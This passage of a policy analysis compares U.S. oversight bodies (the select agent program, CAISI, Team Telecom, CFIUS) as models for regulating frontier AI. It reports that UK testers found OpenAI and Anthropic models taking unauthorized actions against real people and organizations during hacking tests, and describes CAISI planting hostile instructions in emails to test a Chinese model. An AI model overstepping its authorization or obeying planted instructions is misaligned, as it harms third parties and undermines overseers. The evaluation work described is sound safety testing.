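Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of those releases. Many of these laboratories were in places such as hospitals, where a technician may open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterward, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories. Vetting could not have protected them, because nobody knew in advance that they would handle a dangerous germ.

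The public sees little beyond such totals. Federal agencies are not allowed to release records showing which laboratory holds which germ, since a thief could use them. WKYC reported that the program published its first annual report only after the White House called for more openness. Congress can see more. The health secretary must tell two of its committees about a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory within 72 hours of learning of it.

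### Bruce Ivins and the limits of a records check

The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from the government's own biodefense program. It named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, saying he had acted alone.

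No court tested that conclusion. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care by matching rare mutations, and they pointed to his unusual late nights in the laboratory before the mailings. But other people had access to spores from the flask, and some colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests.

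Whether or not Ivins was guilty, his case shows a weakness in the vetting. The attacks came before the FBI's checks existed, but he remained an approved anthrax researcher for several years after the checks began. He had no criminal conviction, and checking him against the nine categories gave no reason to stop him.

After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts studied his medical records with a judge's permission. The panel reported that he had a long history of serious mental illness and had told therapists about break-ins and a plan to poison someone. It concluded that the Army could have found disqualifying information before 2001 if it had looked.

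Officials responded by adding an open-ended question to the vetting for the most dangerous germs. In a 2010 order reprinted by CustomsMobile, President Obama told them to designate a "Tier 1" group of germs with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The group includes anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organizations could work with Tier 1 germs.

These organizations must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and must keep monitoring them afterward. Employees must have a way to report worrying behavior, including their own. The FBI still checks each person against its list, but the laboratory judges suitability because supervisors and colleagues see the person every day.

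This covers some of what a database misses, but colleagues may report someone who is merely odd, and a scientist who fears losing access may avoid seeing a therapist.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax spores and shipped them to laboratories that were developing detectors and other defenses. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that its supposedly dead spores could still grow. A Pentagon review soon established that Dugway had shipped live anthrax to at least 86 laboratories over more than a decade, though nobody became ill.

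Even perfect FBI vetting would not have stopped Dugway from shipping live anthrax spores, because the staff were not trying to harm anyone. The radiation did not reliably kill the spores, and the tests afterward often missed the survivors.

This safety failure also meant that people the FBI had never vetted were handling live anthrax. Dead anthrax is exempt from the rules, so laboratories that received the supposedly dead samples did not need to register or have their staff checked.

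Civilian scientists had to provide the remedy. *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005, as amended), in the Code of Federal Regulations, normally requires a laboratory that wants this exemption to kill the germ with a method it has shown to work, then check that the germ is dead by trying to grow it.

### Agencies that inspect themselves

The CDC and the Agriculture Department also run laboratories that handle these germs, so each regulates an activity it also carries out. In June 2014 the CDC discovered that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax without properly killing it, which may have exposed dozens of employees.

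In 2017, the GAO found that the program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw. The two agencies had tried to reduce this conflict of interest by inspecting each other's laboratories, but they had not formally assessed the risks that remained.

The CDC has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. A CDC inspector who closes a CDC laboratory may embarrass the agency's leaders or delay work they care about. Giving the FBI a larger role wouldn't help, since its analysts are not experts in killing spores or designing laboratories. An independent civilian inspectorate could have the expertise without the conflict of interest, though the CDC's regulators would lose their close contact with its scientists.

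Even an independent inspectorate would oversee only part of the field, because the program covers only listed germs and toxins. Beyond this program, no general federal law on laboratory safety has enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

### Which AI decisions would fit

Vetting with a limited scope suits decisions about people. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version of its model with some safeguards removed, only to selected organizations. A law could require an FBI check on everyone who uses such a model. The user's employer would explain why the person needed it, the FBI would check the person against a list and report any match, and a civilian regulator would grant or refuse access.

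The regulator would not have to read intelligence files about most applicants, and the FBI would not have to judge software. Mistakes would also be easier to trace, because the FBI would be responsible for overlooking a conviction and the regulator for approving a company with no real need for the model.

Congress would need to write a different list for AI, however. The current list bars a veteran with an old dishonorable discharge but not a Chinese citizen on a work visa, because China is not on the U.S. list of state sponsors of terrorism. Spying by powerful states is a larger worry for AI, but a ban by nationality would shut out many of the field's researchers. Officials would probably rely more on suspicion of working for a foreign government, which is the most open-ended part of the check. Those who select trusted partners for early model access under Executive Order 14409 face a similar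 choice.

People with access to a model's weights should face more than a records check. If the law defined access as the select agent program does, it would cover anyone able to copy the file, including system administrators and perhaps staff at a cloud provider. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Germs pose a similar problem, because a thief can grow a large supply from a tiny sample. Tier 1 germs are the better comparison, because employers keep assessing the staff who handle them after the FBI has finished its check.

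Whether an AI model is safe to release is an open question, and the select agent program faces a similar one with some experiments, which need special approval from the civilian agencies. The agencies refused both requests they received in 2023 to produce botulinum toxin by genetic engineering, and approved both they received in 2024. The FBI's list could not have helped them decide, because the danger came from the experiments themselves.

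Parts of a decision to release an AI model could still be settled by factual checks, such as whether the company ran every required test. But someone has to judge whether the tests were good enough, whether the safeguards will hold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. After a general release, the FBI would also have no short list of applicants to check, because anyone could use the model.

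## Cleared staff inside a civilian AI testing center

The FBI can vet the people who handle a dangerous model, but it can't judge how dangerous the model is. Civilian engineers can assess most of the danger with ordinary tests, but the rest may require classified information, such as the weapon-design steps that a model must never explain. One solution is to give a civilian agency some staff with security clearances.

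A cleared liaison unit is a team inside a civilian AI testing center whose members can read classified material and run tests in classified facilities, while the civilian agency stays in the lead. The members may be the agency's own employees or people on loan from elsewhere in government.

A cleared liaison unit differs from a security agency's own office because a civilian official decides what its staff study and what they tell outsiders. The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. Its staff talk regularly with AI companies, but they answer to the NSA's director, who can make those decisions for them.

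The nearest American example is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It has the civilian leadership and some of the access this design calls for, but in 2026 the White House showed that it could easily override the center's choices.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the department's standards agency, which does measurement work and writes voluntary standards but does not license products. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). The companies signed voluntarily, and the institute could not delay a release.

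That November the institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce to bring in experts from other agencies. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the group, so an NSA hacking expert could help design a test without taking charge of it.

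The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center nevertheless kept testing models.

The center changed its name again in 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of the events below happened while it was still CAISI.

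### The May 2026 agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the department had also updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

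The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST said only that the agreements support such testing.

It is also unclear who would lead it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities and requires it to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and testing. The description doesn't include the number of center staff who hold clearances. If most of the cleared people belong to other agencies, CAISI is closer to a host for their work than to a full cleared liaison unit.

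### One evaluation, from access to result

In one evaluation, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights. CAISI's testers did so and ran the model on servers that CAISI controlled, so Z.ai never saw the test questions.

The testers first repeated two of Z.ai's published science and math results to make sure they had set the model up correctly. Then they measured its abilities and tried to make it misbehave. In some tests, they hid hostile instructions in an email or a calendar entry to see whether the model would obey them.

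CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated criminal purpose. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8, and NIST published the results on July 17.

American models usually stay on their developers' systems, so testers need the developers' help. For comparisons in the same report, CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. To measure the models' full abilities, it used versions without the outer filters that block dangerous requests, though the models themselves could still refuse.

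When CAISI tests an unreleased model, it sees how the model answers, while the developer knows how the model was trained. Specialists from other agencies may join the testing. Afterward, the developer can fix the problems CAISI found or release the model without fixing them, because CAISI has no power to stop the release. The public may never learn that the test took place.

A company that hosts the model could in principle read the questions CAISI sends it. This is a problem when the question itself is secret, as a question about a warhead can be. Officials would need a copy of the model on a classified computer to ask such a question, and the company's uncleared engineers could not see the question or the answer. The engineers might learn only that their model had failed somewhere in nuclear physics, which is hard to fix without more detail. A cleared liaison unit could write a version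 of the findings that they are allowed to read, as NNSA staff did with their list of warning signs.

### Measuring DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, shows what the public gains from a detailed report. In DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI concluded in May 2026 that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

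The testers used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. They chose the benchmarks in advance so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The table gives some of the scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32 (estimate) | 46 | 71 |
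| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The first three benchmarks, where DeepSeek did worst, did not appear in the company's own report. PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions.

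CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises toward one as ability grows. CAISI chose the scores that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally.

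On CAISI's published scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The eight-month figure, however, is an average that depends on which fields CAISI chose and how it weighted them. DeepSeek matched GPT-5.5 in one mathematics contest but was far behind it in hacking. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the results for the rest. Readers can raise these objections because CAISI published its method. CAISI also published a result that favors DeepSeek, which cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared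 costs.

### The halt in June

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Those officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

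The reported reason was fear that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together. Budd argued that published findings help researchers and companies, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would let them keep some findings secret.

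Within weeks CAISI was publishing reports on models again, but only on Chinese ones. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on July 17. Six days later CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint study of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed. In early December, NIST's list of the center's publications had no new report devoted to an American model. It had two new general guidance documents, one on responding to incidents and one on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

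This explains why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, described the center as having stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the safety reports on AI systems had stopped. The center still publishes research, but not about the models most Americans use.

The June instruction may not be the only cause. The last test on NIST's list devoted to a single American model dates from 2024, before Trump returned to office. Since then CAISI has mostly written about Chinese competitors, which suited an administration that wanted American companies to win. American models still appear in these reports for comparison, and the GLM-5.2 assessment even included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, one of the models behind the reported worry.

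### Should the results be public?

The case for keeping test results secret is strongest before a model's release. Suppose CAISI finds that a certain prompt gets a new model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If CAISI publishes the prompt before the company fixes the problem, criminals can use it. Even a score alone can help them by showing which model to use or which company's weights to steal. Results from classified tests might also reveal what the government knows about weapons. And because companies' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, a company that expects embarrassing publicity may stop cooperating.

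These arguments are weaker for a model that anyone can download. CAISI disclosed that GLM-5.2 would help build software attacks. A hacker could have found this out in an afternoon, but a company deciding whether to use the model in its products might never have checked.

The main argument for publication is that outsiders can find mistakes. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on the Chrome browser's code. In CAISI's report the previous week, the same model scored 21% on the same test. The testers may have used different settings, and the gap does not change the conclusion, but people can ask about it only because both figures are public. Nobody outside the government can check CAISI's unpublished evaluations in this way.

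Publication also makes it harder for politicians to distort the findings. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's work to please the technology industry. If the reports are secret, neither the critics nor the White House can prove whether that has happened.

CAISI already publishes PortBench scores while keeping the questions private. It could do the same for American models by releasing its methods and overall results soon after the test and withholding the details of a flaw until the company has fixed it. Findings from classified tests could go into a separate annex for cleared readers in Congress. Officials would still argue about what to withhold, but they would have to justify each omission.

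### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has closer ties to the intelligence services than CAISI does, and it publishes more freely. The government founded it in 2023 and placed it in the civilian science and technology department. Many of its staff came from companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

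According to the reference article *AI Security Institute*, the institute's interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. When ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they also promised it would work more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and with the military's research laboratory.

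Someone like Beaumont knows which secret evidence to request and whom to ask, but he might also share his former colleagues' outlook. AISI's record suggests that this has not stopped it from publishing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, though it described general trends rather than grading every model.

In August 2026, the institute also disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests. It changed its testing rules as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute made the disclosure even though secrecy might have protected its reputation and its good relations with the companies.

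The joint study of Kimi K3 shows what the two governments can do together. In one test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Joint work also gives CAISI some protection, since the White House cannot easily silence a British partner that holds the same results.

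### What CAISI would need to keep its own judgment

CAISI has little protection of its own because it rests on decisions by presidents and commerce secretaries, who have already changed its name and priorities twice. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, held the job for four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Supporters think closer ties could bring the center more influence and money.

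A statute could set the center's duties and specify who directs its work. Several bills in Congress would write CAISI into law. The president could probably still dismiss its director, especially after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but officials would need Congress's agreement to change the center's mission.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. With so little money, it has to borrow experts and computers, which gives the lenders influence over what it can test. A separate line in the federal budget would make it harder for the department to punish an unwelcome finding by moving the money elsewhere, though Congress could still do so.

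Control over publication would have mattered most in June. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, unless a named official certified in writing that a particular passage would cause harm. Cairncross could still have blocked a report, but only with that written certification, whereas the public learned of his actual instruction from unnamed sources. The center would also have to commit to publishing before it knew the results, just as it chose DeepSeek's tests before seeing the scores. Otherwise it could withhold poor results for American models while publishing those for Chinese ones.

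CAISI has a conflict of interest because its official duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping the United States dominate international standards. Congress could pass a law moving these promotional duties to another part of the Commerce Department.

Independent access to secrets is the hardest thing for the center to get. An NSA analyst on loan to CAISI will go back to the NSA, where her managers decide on her next promotion, so she may hesitate to contradict them. A permanent CAISI employee has more freedom but still needs the NSA's permission to see its most sensitive files. If NSA officials disliked her conclusions, they could decide that she no longer needed the information, and she might never learn the real reason. Congress could give the center its own secure rooms and computers, a minimum number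 of permanent cleared staff, and the right to appeal to a senior official outside the NSA when it loses access to a file.

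## How security agencies advise the FCC through Team Telecom

A civilian regulator needs fewer intelligence experts of its own if it can ask the security agencies about each case. In an advisory referral, the regulator sends them an application, they study it and make a recommendation, and the regulator decides and publishes its reasons. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works this way with Team Telecom when a company with foreign owners wants to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries.

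An advisory referral gives security agencies less power than a concurrence requirement, because the FCC can license a company over their objections. In practice, the FCC defers to them so heavily that their advice can work much like a veto.

The FCC grants the licenses under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934. It must find that each one serves the public interest, a broad test that covers competition as well as security. A hostile owner could use a phone company to read, block or misdirect other people's messages.

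### China Mobile's eight-year wait

The FCC has sought the executive branch's views on foreign ownership since the 1990s. "Team Telecom" began as an informal name for the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, according to an FCC notice (2020). The group had no binding deadlines. The FCC proposed some in 2016, with a single 90-day extension for hard cases, but still had not adopted them four years later.

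China Mobile, a carrier owned by the Chinese government, applied for an international license through its American subsidiary in September 2011. Team Telecom and the company discussed possible safeguards for years. In July 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that passes Team Telecom's advice to the FCC, recommended refusal. It said the two sides had been unable to resolve the security concerns (NTIA, 2018).

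On May 9, 2019, all five commissioners voted to deny the application. According to the FCC (2019), the executive branch had never before asked it to refuse one of these licenses on security grounds. The security agencies had taken almost seven years to give their advice, and the FCC acted on it ten months later.

China Mobile could not offer the service while it waited, so the delay had the same effect as a refusal. But nobody had to publish a reason, and the company had no decision to challenge. Chinese carriers that already held licenses could keep operating until someone reviewed them, so delay worked in their favor.

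The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined three of those carriers in a June 2020 report. It found that Team Telecom had visited China Telecom's American subsidiary only twice since the company signed a security agreement in 2007. Team Telecom had no security agreement with China Unicom's subsidiary, so there were no commitments for it to check.

### The procedure since 2020

President Trump gave Team Telecom a formal structure on April 4, 2020, through Executive Order 13913, *Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*. The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are its other permanent members. Eleven named advisers, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce and the director of national intelligence, may object to the committee's most serious recommendations but cannot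 vote on them.

When an applicant with significant foreign ownership files, it answers standard questions about its owners, its ties to foreign governments, its finances, its legal record and how its network will operate. The FCC then refers the application to the committee, which can ask for more information.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | The director of national intelligence, drawing on the intelligence agencies | 30 days |
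| Initial review | The committee | 120 days |
| Secondary assessment, if standard safeguards are not enough | The committee | 90 more days |
| Objections to a refusal, a revocation or unusual conditions | The advisers | 21 days |
| Delivery to the FCC | The Commerce Department's telecommunications office | 7 days |

The committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection to a license, or recommend that the FCC refuse it or grant it with conditions. Companies usually accept such conditions in a mitigation agreement, which might require them to store American customers' records in the United States or tell the government before changing suppliers. By majority vote, the committee can also reopen an existing license and recommend new conditions or revocation.

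If the members cannot agree on a recommendation, they vote, and the attorney general breaks a tie. If the vote concerns a refusal, a revocation or unusual conditions, the president must learn of it and any dissent at least 15 days before the FCC receives the recommendation. This gives the White House time to settle the dispute privately, so the FCC may never learn how divided its advisers were.

The committee must recommend action whenever it finds "credible evidence" of a risk to national security or law enforcement. The FCC's test is broader because it must also weigh that risk against benefits, such as the lower prices a new carrier might bring to millions of people. If the FCC adopts the committee's conclusion without doing this, neither body will have considered whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

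### How China Telecom lost its license

The regulator can also prompt its advisers. When the FCC refused China Mobile in 2019, Commissioner Brendan Carr asked the security agencies to consider whether the same reasons applied to China Telecom and China Unicom (Stimson, 2019, *FCC Says Hard “No” to China Mobile’s Offer For Telecom Services Here*). China Telecom's American subsidiary had held international licenses since the early 2000s.

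On April 9, 2020, the agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's licenses. They accused the company of breaking its 2007 agreement to protect American records from unauthorized access and to tell the government about important changes to its services, according to Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom’s Authorizations*.

FCC staff ordered the company to explain why it should keep the licenses, and it replied in June. The commissioners opened formal proceedings in December, took another round of written arguments and voted to revoke them in October 2021, 18 months after the recommendation. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) concluded that the Chinese government could force the company to help with spying, and that the company had been neither candid nor reliable. It also found that the company had deliberately violated two of the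 five promises in the 2007 agreement.

The commissioners reasoned that more promises from China Telecom would not help, because mitigation depends on trusting the company to keep them. They gave the company 60 days to stop the licensed services. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

### Public reasons and a classified section

The FCC used the same approach in June 2026, when it refused a license to Digitalsystem Technology, a small Los Angeles company that is 70% owned by a Chinese citizen living in the United States. The committee had concluded that Chinese law could compel the owner to assist China's intelligence services, and had complained that the company gave "conflicting, incomplete, and/or misleading" answers.

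Digitalsystem could read the unclassified case against it and had a month to respond. It argued that citizenship alone had never disqualified an applicant, and offered to block access from mainland China to its American network controls. In the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the commissioners agreed that citizenship alone was not disqualifying, but they treated it as one of several relevant facts and doubted that the company would keep its promises.

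As they had with China Telecom, the commissioners based the refusal "solely" on unclassified evidence and added that classified evidence supported the same result. This protects secrets while giving the company, the public and a court a complete argument to test.

It is hard to know how far the public argument reflects the real one. The classified section of the Digitalsystem order runs from paragraph 53 to 98, nearly half of the document. The executive order lets the committee give the FCC classified evidence without showing it to the applicant. Commissioners who have read 46 paragraphs of classified evidence may find the public evidence more convincing than they otherwise would, even if they try to set the classified evidence aside.

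### When advice works as a veto

The FCC followed the security agencies' recommendations in the China Mobile, China Telecom and Digitalsystem cases. This doesn't prove that the agencies have a veto, since an FCC free to disagree would also follow good advice in strong cases. A better test would be a case in which the FCC saw large benefits in a license that the agencies wanted refused. None of these three was close to that, because the commissioners saw little public benefit to weigh against the risks.

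The agencies can delay a license without recommending anything. In August 2026, Team Telecom began reviewing applications connected with a joint venture between T-Mobile and the investment firm Oak Hill Capital. The FCC said it would not act on them until the review was over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile’s $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026).

The 2020 deadlines limit this power less than they seem to. The 120 days begin only when the attorney general decides the applicant's answers are complete. The FCC referred Digitalsystem's application in June 2024, and the recommendation arrived 657 days later, more than three times the 210 days allowed for the two reviews. The FCC then took only 89 days to hear the company's objections and decide.

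The agencies probably exert most of their influence through mitigation, in which Justice Department lawyers negotiate terms with the company and the FCC makes compliance a condition of the license. A company that wants to start selling soon has good reason to sign, even if it thinks a demand is excessive. The FCC then receives terms that both sides have accepted, so it never has to choose between the agencies and the company.

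About 58% of referrals needed mitigation in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. Team Telecom concluded twice as many cases as in the previous year, partly by clearing old ones, and signed 23 new agreements. It also closed 20 cases about new undersea cables without a secondary assessment, after working out terms with companies such as Google and Meta the year before.

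The agreements require monitoring and enforcement. The Justice Department was monitoring 209 of them by the end of that year, including some from foreign-investment reviews, but it made only 11 site visits, nine of them in the first three months. It referred one company's violation to the FCC, which in 2026 imposed the first fine for breaking a Team Telecom agreement. The security agencies depend on the FCC for such penalties because it has the power to punish licensees.

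Adam Chan, an FCC national security official, said in the Hudson Institute's *Protecting US Communications* that the commission was "more closely integrated than ever" with its security counterparts. Regular contact helps commissioners understand the agencies' advice, but it may also make them less willing to reject it. Commissioners who do reject it have less protection from removal than they had before *Trump v. Slaughter*.

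Congress could make the FCC more independent in practice without giving it the final say on intelligence. It could set a fixed deadline that runs from the referral, let the FCC proceed if the agencies miss it, and require the FCC to explain what benefits it weighed against the risk. An agency that needed more time would then have to ask for it publicly.

### Companies that no longer need a license

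Revoking China Telecom's licenses did not remove the company from the United States, because the licenses covered only its work as a common carrier, which offers service to the public at large. A carrier that negotiates private contracts with selected customers does not need such a license. Tech Newsday's *China Telecom To Continue Services After FCC Revokes Authorization* reported that the company told the FCC it would continue its private business after the deadline.

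In the bipartisan report *Stranger Pings* (2026), the House Select Committee on China found that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom still had equipment and network connections in the United States, although the FCC had refused or revoked their licenses. The FCC could limit what the companies sold but could not make them leave. The committee also found unusual internet traffic around the time of some Chinese hacks, though the timing alone doesn't show that the carriers helped. It urged Congress to let Team Telecom review private contracts as well.

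The FCC has meanwhile tried to use its existing powers to reach more companies. A rule published in April 2026 requires FCC-regulated companies to report control by a foreign adversary and any later changes in that control. Mondaq's *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules for FCC Regulatees* describes this as a shift from occasional reviews to continuous disclosure.

The FCC has also proposed withdrawing automatic permission to provide domestic service, which carriers have had since 1999, from companies on its "Covered List" of security threats. These companies could still apply individually, but Team Telecom would review their applications and the FCC would presume that they should be denied, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026).

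### What an AI version would need

US law does not require a license to release an AI model, so security agencies have no applications to advise on. Team Telecom reviews Google's and Meta's undersea cables but has no authority over the AI models whose traffic the cables carry.

Congress could require developers to apply to a civilian regulator before releasing a frontier model. The regulator would refer only the riskiest models to the NSA and the Energy and Homeland Security departments, much as the FCC refers only applicants with foreign owners. Standard questions could cover who can copy the weights, what the safety tests found and which safeguards a user could remove. Intelligence analysts would add what they know about foreign attempts to steal or misuse the model.

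The agencies might then recommend a limited release to vetted users, or a delay while the company fixed a flaw. The regulator would weigh this advice against the benefits of release, such as helping software companies find their own security holes. It could publish the agencies' unclassified advice, the company's reply, the conditions and its reasons, with trade secrets blacked out.

An AI regulator would find it harder than the FCC does to base its decisions on unclassified evidence alone. The telecommunications cases depended largely on who owned a company and what Chinese law required, both of which are public. The strongest evidence against an AI model might be a hacking group's messages, which the NSA would not want anyone to cite. The regulator might then refuse the model and publish a weaker reason that didn't decide the case. It would be more honest to let the regulator rely on secret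 evidence but require it to disclose that the evidence changed the result.

The reviews would also take too long. Even if the agencies met their deadlines, two reviews totaling 210 days would use up most of the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that CAISI measured in May 2026. An AI law would need a review lasting weeks, with questions that companies could answer while still training the model.

The FCC's domestic rules suggest a lighter approach. In 1999 the commission gave all carriers automatic permission rather than exempting them from licensing, so that it could still withdraw permission from a particular company. Congress could similarly give every developer automatic permission to release models, but let a civilian regulator suspend it after hearing from the security agencies. Most companies would never wait for a review, and the regulator would have a legal way to act on the agencies'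 advice.

This would work best for models that stay on the developer's computers, because the company can switch off access. It would do little about an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The regulator could ban American companies from selling services based on it, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

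## Review by interagency committee under CFIUS

When a foreign investor wants to buy all or part of an American business, several departments review the deal together through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). They share the decision, whereas the FCC alone issues licenses, with advice from the security agencies. CFIUS can clear the deal, attach conditions or send the case to the president, who alone can prohibit it.

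### Who sits on the committee

CFIUS's nine regular members are the departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the White House's trade and science offices. The Agriculture Department joins for cases about farming and food, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025.

The Treasury secretary chairs the committee. The Treasury has a reason to want each deal to succeed, because its usual work includes attracting foreign investment. For each case, the Treasury picks a co-lead agency that knows the business, such as the Energy Department for a power company. The co-lead negotiates any conditions and later checks that the company meets them. When CFIUS clears a deal, officials from the Treasury and the co-lead certify to Congress that no security concerns remain.

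The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, assesses the threat but has no vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565*, the director must give CFIUS an analysis that identifies any gaps in what the agencies know, within 30 days after the committee accepts a case. The director "shall serve no policy role" beyond that. This separation makes it harder for officials to shape the intelligence to fit the decision they want, but it is incomplete because the NSA contributes to the director's analysis and belongs to the Defense Department, which votes.

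### From filing to decision

Suppose an investment fund owned by a foreign government wants 30% of an American company that designs advanced chips. Most filings are voluntary, but this one is mandatory because a foreign state would gain a large stake in a sensitive technology. The case could go through five stages:

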